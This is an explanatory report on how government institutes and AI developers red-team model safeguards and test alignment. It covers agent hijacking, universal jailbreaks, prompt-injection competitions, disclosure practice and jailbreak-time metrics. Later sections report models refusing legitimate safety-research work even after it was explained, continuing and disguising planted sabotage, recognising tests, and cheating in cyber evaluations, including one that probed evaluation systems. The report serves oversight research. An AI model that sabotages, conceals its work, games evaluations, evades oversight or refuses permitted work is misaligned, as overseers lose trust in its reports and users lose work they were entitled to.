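The two flaws it found were of a traditional kind and at first seemed useless because other security measures blocked them. An attacker who combined them with an agent hijack could, under certain circumstances, have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

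Sources disagree slightly about who underestimated the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers thought them unexploitable, but OpenAI says CAISI did. OpenAI's account is first-hand. It also makes the exercise more instructive, because it means the specialists who found the flaws nearly dismissed them. A team that knew only software security, or only AI, might have stopped investigating.

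The chain succeeded only about 50% of the time, but an attacker can try it on more than one user. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who targeted four users would succeed against at least one of them about 94% of the time.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. The type of flaw may partly explain the speed. Engineers can often correct a mistake in ordinary software exactly, whereas a classifier that misses disguised text has no single faulty line of code to correct. Fixing one flaw is also enough to stop an attack that depends on several in sequence, even if the agent can still be hijacked.

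### Results from 2026

The UK AISI exercises in OpenAI's 2026 system cards were mainly about cyberattacks, and the safeguards did not do well. For GPT-5.5, released in April, the institute found a universal jailbreak that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card.

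OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified from other outside teams' campaigns, but the public record contains no independent retest against the one AISI found. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the same result from the institute's side, so readers don't have to rely on the company alone.

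GPT-5.6 followed in July. AISI could again read the monitor's reasoning, and could also see the exact wording of the policy and how the classifiers labelled each attempt in real time. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as looking for vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

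FAR.AI's collection of known jailbreaks, by contrast, failed against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, since AISI's experts could see how the safeguards responded and devise new attacks. OpenAI may also have fixed some of the vulnerabilities before FAR.AI ran its test.

For its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concentrated on the model itself. In September it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it is in only one layer of the safeguards and was measured on attacks OpenAI chose.

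The US government and UK AISI both attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June, as did private companies and Anthropic's own staff. Three days after the release, none of them had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This result isn't enough to rank Fable 5 above GPT-5.6, because Anthropic doesn't say how much of the testing AISI did or what access it had. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which made the safeguards easier to defend but prevented some people from getting help with their code.

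Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's conclusions.

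### Telling others about a flaw

In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it time to produce a fix, and then publishes. Customers can install the fix, and other engineers learn from the mistake. Government testers also report to the company privately, but the summary the public later gets leaves out the working attack.

In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on how much of the usual system for reporting security flaws could work for AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they suggested two kinds of programme, a "safeguard bypass bounty programme" and a "safeguard bypass disclosure programme". A bounty programme pays people for the flaws they find, while a disclosure programme, in ordinary security practice, gives them a place to report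 flaws and need not pay.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies advised developers to define what counts as a successful bypass, and to look for weaknesses themselves and deal with them before inviting the public. They also recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique number. They warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

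A software flaw report normally explains how to trigger the flaw, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that a report on a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. It also recommends naming the policy that the output violates. This information would help a developer decide what to fix first and notice when a flaw is likely to affect other systems.

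*Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security problems, argues that attempts to adapt the old system are "doomed to fail" because AI systems differ too much from other software. For example, if a company builds a product on another company's model, it may be unclear whether one or both of them are responsible for a jailbreak. Joint exercises avoid much of this difficulty because the testers already have an agreement with the developer, know its policy and can reach its engineers. The success of these exercises is therefore weak evidence that a public reporting system would work as well.

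Outsiders have a harder time reporting vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argued that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix one once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks, so he has a stake in the matter as well as plenty of experience.

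Even with a good channel, the people using it may disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. It takes into account how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

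Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. When Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. But the score depends on what existing tools can do, so if a rival releases a more capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 will become less severe on this measure, even though an attacker can do as much with the jailbreak as before.

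AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre also left open how to handle jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. AISI might find one while testing a company's unreleased safeguards with the help of confidential documents, and suspect that it would also work on a competitor's product. The competitor needs to know, but a useful warning might reveal how the first company's safeguards work. Publishing the attack would warn all developers, but it would also help people who want to misuse the models.

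## How long it takes to break a safeguard

Joint exercises show how one company's safeguards change over a few months. To find out whether safeguards are improving across the industry, testers have to measure many models the same way over several years. UK AISI has come closest to doing this, though it counted harmful answers in 2024 and by 2025 was instead timing how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak.

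### Counting harmful answers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its first published safeguard tests in April 2024, on models already available to the public, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It published the results that May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which identifies the four models only by colour.

The testers put two sets of harmful questions to each model, first plainly and then with an attack. One set was HarmBench, a public benchmark. The other was private and asked for information that hardly anyone would need for a legitimate purpose. The testers used a separate attack for each model, which they adjusted on a small number of questions and then tried on questions they had held back. The attacks were basic and went through the ordinary customer interface.

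An automated grader, backed up by human experts, scored each answer on whether the model complied with the request or refused. AISI reported compliance both for the model's first answer and for the most compliant of five answers to the same attack and question.

Testers need to measure correctness as well as compliance, because an attack may garble the answer, and wrong instructions for a weapon are less dangerous than right ones. The harmful questions had no correct answers that AISI could report, so it measured correctness on harmless questions about similar subjects, with and without the attack.

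Without an attack, most of the models rarely complied, though the Green model complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With an attack, all four models complied at least once in five tries on almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported a figure of 90% to 100%. Correctness on the harmless questions did not fall substantially, so the attacks probably left the models' knowledge intact.

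This was good evidence that the safeguards of the time were weak. But when every model scores close to 100%, you can't tell from the scores which is the weakest. Taking the best of five tries makes this worse, because it shrinks the differences between models. If the tries are independent, a model that complies on 37% of them will comply at least once in five about 90% of the time, and a model that complies on 60% will do so 99% of the time.

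A fixed attack also goes out of date once developers train their models to recognise it. AISI wrote in 2024 that it wanted better measures of how plausible it was that users would find and use a particular attack.

### Why the measure became time

Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, explained its approach in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the end of 2025 (Davies, 2025). He thinks the attacks that matter are those that help someone through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with a model. That person needs a method that keeps producing accurate answers until the project is finished, because one shocking answer of the kind people post on social media isn't much help.

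AISI had found such a recipe for every system it had tested, but the time it took varied, so time was a more useful way to compare safeguards. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also needs a measure of time, because its estimate of risk depends on how long safeguards delay a novice. Davies still called time a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones.

Timing ends when the team has a universal jailbreak that makes the model give prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. The April 2024 attacks might well have met this standard, since a single attack per model worked on nearly all the questions. But AISI's account of them doesn't include development times, so the attacks can't be the first point in the series.

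### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known result is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025. It compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. AISI's red team tried to get both to answer requests about biological misuse. Breaking the first took an expert ten minutes, because a publicly known attack worked on it. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, and the team had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The figure of "about 40-fold" comes from dividing seven hours by ten minutes, which gives 42.

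The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise "between model generations" and "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That wording suggests a more general advance than the evidence shows. The evidence comes from one team's work on two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse, and AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both.

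Jailbreak times differed just as much between models, and even within one model, at a single point in time. Davies described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Comparing an early chatbot's answers about fraud with a later one's answers about viruses could therefore make safeguards seem to have improved greatly when they had not.

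AISI attributes the unevenness mainly to how much work companies put into their defences and where they put it. A classifier built to catch biological requests does not catch requests on other subjects. Some subjects are also easier to defend because few people have innocent reasons to ask about them. Even in a well-defended area, AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak. Models with published weights remained easy to attack, 15 times easier than closed ones according to the summary published with Davies's talk.

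A difference between two times may also be due to luck. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute it works. If two systems are equally strong, the chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). A gap of 42 to 1 would then turn up in about one comparison in 43, so luck alone is a poor explanation for AISI's result. It's a somewhat better one if AISI picked this pair from many because the gap was so striking. The first system fell to a known attack and the second did not, which also points to a real difference. But a twofold gap would turn up by luck one time in three, so small differences between single attempts are close to meaningless.

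The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the ten-minute figure. Most of those ten minutes presumably went on finding and trying an attack that somebody else had already invented. If the expert had found it in five minutes, the improvement would have been 84-fold, without making anyone safer. The added delay of about seven hours, a day's work for an expert, is a steadier figure and the one a safety case can use. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but the comparison doesn't measure how much longer, or whether a novice could make use of the answers.

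### The series in 2026

In May 2026, the New York Times reported that Davies's team had recently broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reprints the article. The article doesn't name the model, but the time and date match those of the cyber jailbreak in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5.

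The table below sets this result beside earlier and later ones. Dates for 2026 are those of the models' releases.

| Date | System | Domain | Access | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Four unnamed models | Mixed harmful questions | Ordinary customer interface | Not given | Almost every question answered within five tries |
| 2024–25 | Unnamed system | Biology | Details not given | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak using a known attack |
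| Six months later | Unnamed system | Biology | Details not given | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Test requests supplied by OpenAI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not given | Not given | Not given | No universal jailbreak found by three days after release |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and live classifier labels | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

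The seven hours were for biology, where companies had concentrated their efforts, and the six were for cyberattacks, so the slightly lower figure doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. The ten minutes that Davies reported for harms outside biology may be a fairer starting point for cyber safeguards. On that basis they had improved a great deal, but the comparison is shaky because Davies didn't list the other harms or name the model.

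GPT-5.6 seems to have been no harder to break than GPT-5.5, although the testers could see the classifiers' decisions as they worked, which would have sped them up. OpenAI later claimed that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks. This figure is closer to AISI's old compliance score than to a measure of time, and it can't be converted into a time.

The Star reported in May that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, but Anthropic reported in June that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A failed attempt can still give a minimum time for breaking a safeguard if the testers' hours are known. If AISI's experts tried for 100 hours, Fable 5 has by far the strongest safeguards in the table, but if they tried for only three, the result is less impressive than GPT-5.5's six hours.

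The UK AI Security Institute intended to publish the Trends Report regularly, which would have made new results comparable with the old ones. None of the posts listed on its blog up to 26 October 2026 announces a second edition. For now, further results depend on what companies choose to put in their system cards.

### A public competition

Expert teams are small, and each produces only a handful of results per model. A competition open to the public produces many more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI and UK AISI, describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper covers 22 models, some unreleased at the time.

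UK AISI sponsored the competition along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and coordinated the judging with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Automated judges made the first decision on each entry, and human experts from AISI were available for appeals.

The participants attacked agents in 44 simulated jobs. For example, one agent was a medical clerk that could look up any patient's records but was supposed to discuss only the current user's, and an attack succeeded if the agent disclosed someone else's. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation.

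The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per rule, the attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they broke close to 100% for most models, including two that hadn't been in the competition.

The competition compares many models under the same conditions, which the series of expert times does not. But its numbers don't measure how long an attack takes, and they don't cover universal jailbreaks for weapons. An agent that reveals a medical record may still refuse to discuss nerve gas.

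### Capability and resistance

When Davies started this work, some people expected the problem to disappear as models became clever enough to detect attempts to trick them and refuse. The competition made it possible to test whether cleverer models were harder to fool.

AISI compared each model's resistance to the competition's attacks with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097. This means a straight line relating the two accounts for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. Using that line to predict a model's resistance would give typical errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time, because √(1 − 0.097) is about 0.95.

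Davies acknowledged that more capable models tended to do slightly better, but he thought the effect was far too small to explain a 40-fold increase in jailbreak time. He attributed the increase to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and training.

A second competition produced almost the same correlation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include UK AISI and CAISI staff, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

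Attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models, with a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success (R² of about 0.10). With only 13 models, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time if capability made no difference.

A weak correlation across companies could hide a stronger effect within each one. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones were more resistant. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But this comparison of three models doesn't show whether capability or some other difference in how Anthropic trained them explains the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

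Greater capability can help the attacker. AISI points out that a model may understand a language or an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. Upgrading the main model but not the monitor may therefore make a product easier to attack. Officials shouldn't assume that a developer's next model will be safer from misuse because it is more capable.

### What the hours depend on

Jailbreak times depend on the attackers' skill, which also improves. Davies said that every time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the team became twice as fast between 2025 and 2026, a safeguard that took six hours to break in 2026 would have taken 12 in 2025. The published times would then understate how much safeguards had improved.

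Having today's team attack an old system again would not be a fair check, because the people who broke it already know how. A fair rerun would need equally skilled testers who had never seen the earlier attack, and the developer would have to keep the old model and its safeguards running for them. AISI could instead ask new testers to attack a fixed reference system when they join and use their times to adjust later results. The new testers would need to start without having learned anything about that system from their colleagues.

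Testers' access also distorts the times. AISI notes that the versions it tests sometimes have different safeguards from the public product. Testers may also see information that no customer gets, as in the 2025 exercises, and they generally break safeguards faster when they have more of it. A developer that shares more with testers could therefore appear to have weaker safeguards than one that shares less. This gives developers an incentive to share less, which is one reason to publish the access conditions next to every time.

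The order in which a team tests models matters because attacks that work on one model can work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and found that they worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Participants may have inflated these figures by adapting successful attacks from one model to the next, but the same pattern appeared in the earlier competition.

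A team that starts with the strongest system might spend six hours on it and then break a weaker one in minutes with the same attack. If it had started with the weaker system, it would have recorded a longer time for that system and perhaps no shorter time for the strongest. AISI's ten-minute result already depends on reusing an existing attack, since somebody had published one that worked before the timed test began.

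People who want to cause harm can also choose which model to attack. The relevant measure is therefore the shortest time needed to break any model capable enough for their purpose, and the industry average or the best result would be misleading. A novice who can't break the best-defended model will try one with weaker safeguards or download one whose weights are public.

AISI still sees value in strong safeguards. If the most capable models are well defended, criminals have to wait until a poorly defended one catches up, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. At the end of 2025, AISI estimated the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. A jailbreak that takes hours to find would shorten that wait for anyone who could find it or get a copy.

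Automation raises a more basic difficulty, because the time a person spends on an attack no longer reflects the resources it takes. In the demonstration The Star describes, four experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a refusal from a chatbot, then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

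If a program searches overnight for a way past a safeguard, the expert running it might record only half an hour of work. That figure leaves out the weeks spent writing the program, which don't have to be repeated for the next model. Recorded human time could therefore fall sharply because testers had better tools, even if no safeguard had become weaker. An attacker with the same tools would also need less time, but the older figure may still be the better estimate for an attacker without them.

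Testers could deal with much of this by also publishing how much computing an attack used, how many queries it took, and how many the developer's systems flagged. An attack that takes ten minutes of a person's time but 5,000 flagged queries is quick only for a tester whose account is exempt from bans.

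## Simulated tests of alignment and of control measures

In an alignment test, testers give a model an ordinary task in an artificial environment, make a harmful shortcut available, and watch whether the model takes it. With no human attacker, they can't measure how long an attack takes, so they usually report the share of runs in which the model misbehaved.

### Building the temptation

In November 2025, UK AISI published *Investigating models for misalignment*, which reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account and also covers tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.

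The testers first chose to look for sabotage of AI safety research. Companies already use models as research assistants, and an assistant could secretly weaken the guardrails of a future model or slip a subtle bug into the software that monitors it. For each scenario, the testers described what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like, because a model that does a task badly may be bad at it rather than sabotaging it.

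Building a whole AI company as a realistic workplace for the test would have been impractical, so a second model, the evaluator, simulated one as the test went along. It wrote the messages from human colleagues and the output of every tool the tested model used. AISI started from Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for tests of this kind. Without enough guidance, Petri's evaluator could invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so AISI copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

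The testers varied four features of the job: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether a human user was present. For instance, the model might prepare training data meant to make it less inclined to preserve itself, while in a matching scenario the data would be for a different model. Sabotage in only the first scenario would suggest that the model was protecting itself, but sabotage in both would need another explanation. Everyday research, such as improving a model's maths, served as a comparison.

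The evaluator can rewind a conversation and try another approach, which complicates counting the results. It often does this after the model refuses or mentions that it might be in a test. Suppose a model mentions a test in the first two versions of a conversation but not in the third. The rate of such mentions is 100% if testers count a mention in any version, 67% if they average over the versions, and zero if they count only the last. Souly and colleagues measured the rate in all three ways.

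An AI grader then searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people read a sample of the ones it flagged. All the transcripts in the sample were false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that wasn't the best one.

### No sabotage, but many refusals

The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused the work. They sometimes objected that a model's self-preservation could be valid, that they shouldn't help to train themselves, or that a change to a live product needed human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The purpose of the research affected refusals most, and whether the model was working on itself or on another model made no overall difference.

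The same thing happened in AISI's own office. A researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models would claim to be in real use while being tested. Sonnet refused until the researcher explained why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

A refusal is much less worrying than sabotage because the user can see it and find another way to do the work. But testers can't learn from a refused task whether the model would have sabotaged it. If a model refuses half of 200 tasks, a finding of "no sabotage" rests on the other 100. The test itself may have caused some of the refusals. The evaluator, which AISI had told to look for misalignment, sometimes made innocent tasks sound sinister. For example, it turned a task about improving maths into one about doing pupils' homework for them.

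AISI repeated the exercise on newer models with 297 scenarios, in which the models worked without human help. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) reports that none of them started to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, so there is more evidence for this finding in these two models than there was in the earlier exercise. The scenarios aren't a random sample of real research tasks, and even if they were, finding no sabotage in 297 of them would be compatible with sabotage in up to about 1% of tasks.

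In a new kind of test, AISI had another model generate a realistic history of sabotage, cut it off at some point, and gave it to the tested model as its own work so far. The tested model could expose and correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide its sabotage. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If those percentages held for all continued sabotage, Mythos would have both continued and disguised sabotage in about one test in 22, and the other two in fewer than one in 300. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

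These tests put models in a situation they may never face in practice. The most likely real case is a company where one model takes over another's unfinished work. AISI thinks a model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it in untested situations, but calls the relationship unclear. The 7% is therefore a reason to check handovers between models, but it doesn't measure how likely Mythos Preview is to sabotage a project.

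### Recognising a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. Because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), it may behave well in a test but misbehave in deployment.

Suppose a model sabotages 10% of the tasks it believes are real and none that it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see sabotage in 2% of runs. If it also mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, it will sabotage 8% of real tasks, four times the rate the testers saw. If it recognised every test, testers would see no sabotage, however often it sabotaged real tasks.

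A model can recognise a test from the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task, since few models have yet had to decide how their own successors should behave. To separate the two, AISI collected records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks through its simulator. It then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The early Opus 4.5 did best, at 62%.

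The simulated office was fairly convincing, but models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from AISI's ordinary work, and often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because a model given the same sensitive task by a real company might also suspect a test, and the result would then still apply. This argument holds only if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, and a model with access to a company's real systems may find evidence that the work is genuine.

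A model that can spot a test when asked may not think of it unasked, so the testers also searched the models' answers and written reasoning for any mention of a possible test. When the models could reason before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned one in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but this is weaker evidence because AISI couldn't read its reasoning. A mention doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. Models often raised the possibility, went on with the task, and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

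In April 2026, every model in the larger study could still reliably pick out the test scenarios if asked. That month AISI also described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that it had confined to a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of the people in charge, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Evaluators who want to disguise a test therefore have to remove many indirect clues, such as those that reveal who is running it, as well as explicit references to testing.

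A model may also pass a test because its developer trained it on similar situations, without having learned to behave well elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training. It also warned that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Checking the testers

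An auditing game measures how often alignment testers miss a flaw that is known to be there. One team plants a flaw in some models, and another team tries to work out which models have it. Because the organisers know which models were altered, they can calculate what share of the planted flaws the second team found and how many unaltered models it wrongly flagged.

In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging would undermine capability evaluations in particular, because a dangerous model could appear harmless and get weaker safeguards than it needs.

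The value of a sandbagging test depends on both the share of sandbagging models it detects and the share of honest models it wrongly flags. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is sandbagging. If a method that detects 80% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones does not flag the model, the official's estimate should fall to about 5%. If the method detects only 30% of sandbagging models, with the same false positive rate, the estimate should fall only to 16%, which makes the test hardly worth running.

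The game measures how well methods find flaws that people planted. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might do it less skilfully than the models the first team trained, or in a way that neither team thought of. A good score is therefore weaker evidence about natural sandbagging than a bad score, because a method that misses flaws in a controlled game can hardly be trusted outside it.

### What changes a model's behaviour

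When a model misbehaves in a test, testers still have to find out why. A model that deletes a message recommending that it be replaced may be trying to survive, or it may have misunderstood its instructions. Testers can change one feature of the situation at a time and see whether the behaviour changes.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*, collecting 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, a model that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the model. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned", because a harmless explanation is often possible.

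They varied 12 features of the environments. Six were strategic, meaning that they would matter to a model pursuing a goal of its own, such as a threat to replace it or the chance that a human would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and an instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of. The researchers set the features at random and independently of each other, then fitted the formula

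P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

where b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's setting. In this formula, each feature multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned act. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%. Odds are useful here because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

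AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that giving a model an explicit goal, or a goal that conflicted with what the humans wanted, multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Instructions not to act against people's wishes, or to consult them when unsure, also had large effects. Conflicting goals seemed to have more influence on more capable models, though individual models varied a lot.

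To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much each improved the formula's fit to the data. The share they credited to the strategic features was

(A − B + C) / 2C

where A is the improvement from the strategic features alone, B the improvement from the others alone, and C the improvement from all 12. If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the strategic share would be 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, it was between 30% and 70%.

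AISI's post says that these results support the claim that earlier examples of bad behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment, but the paper says that its work provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about scheming. The paper's position is easier to defend, because the results depend on which features the researchers chose and which they called strategic, a choice they describe as a judgement call.

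One of their own examples shows how misleading a strategic feature can be. An employee asked an AI assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counted as misbehavior. The newest Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no conflict of goals, but often asked the employee for clarification when there was one. The statistics therefore show a strong response to conflicting goals, even though the models seem more cautious than rebellious in the transcripts.

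Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything made little difference to the models' behaviour. This also counts against a simple explanation that the models were scheming, since the behaviour of a model pursuing a goal should depend heavily on whether the act would work. However, the researchers admit that they made this feature harder to notice than the conflicts and threats.

Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare that the first versions of the environments typically produced none, and the researchers had to modify them until some appeared. This can create a false pattern. Suppose a tester keeps adjusting a scenario in which a model faces replacement until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The threat may not have caused the misbehaviour, because the tester had adjusted everything else to produce it with the threat in place. To reduce this problem,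 Järviniemi and colleagues tried their adjustments on random combinations of features and random models. Their results can therefore help explain what influences misbehaviour, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

### Cheating at other tests

Around the end of 2025, AISI's evidence was fairly reassuring. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments and without harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By July 2026, AISI had found models breaking rules in tests that weren't designed to elicit rule-breaking.

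The tests were capability evaluations in which a model had to hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each had rules about what the model could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the evaluation software for the solution.

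AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and by every model it checked. CyberScoop lists the models as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. That is 67 runs, based on the 475 runs per model given in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). These are minimum figures, because AISI used another AI model to search the records and it may have missed some cases.

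Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI infers from this that the details of training matter a great deal, which is moderately good news, since developers can change how they train a model.

In one case, a setup error by AISI made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

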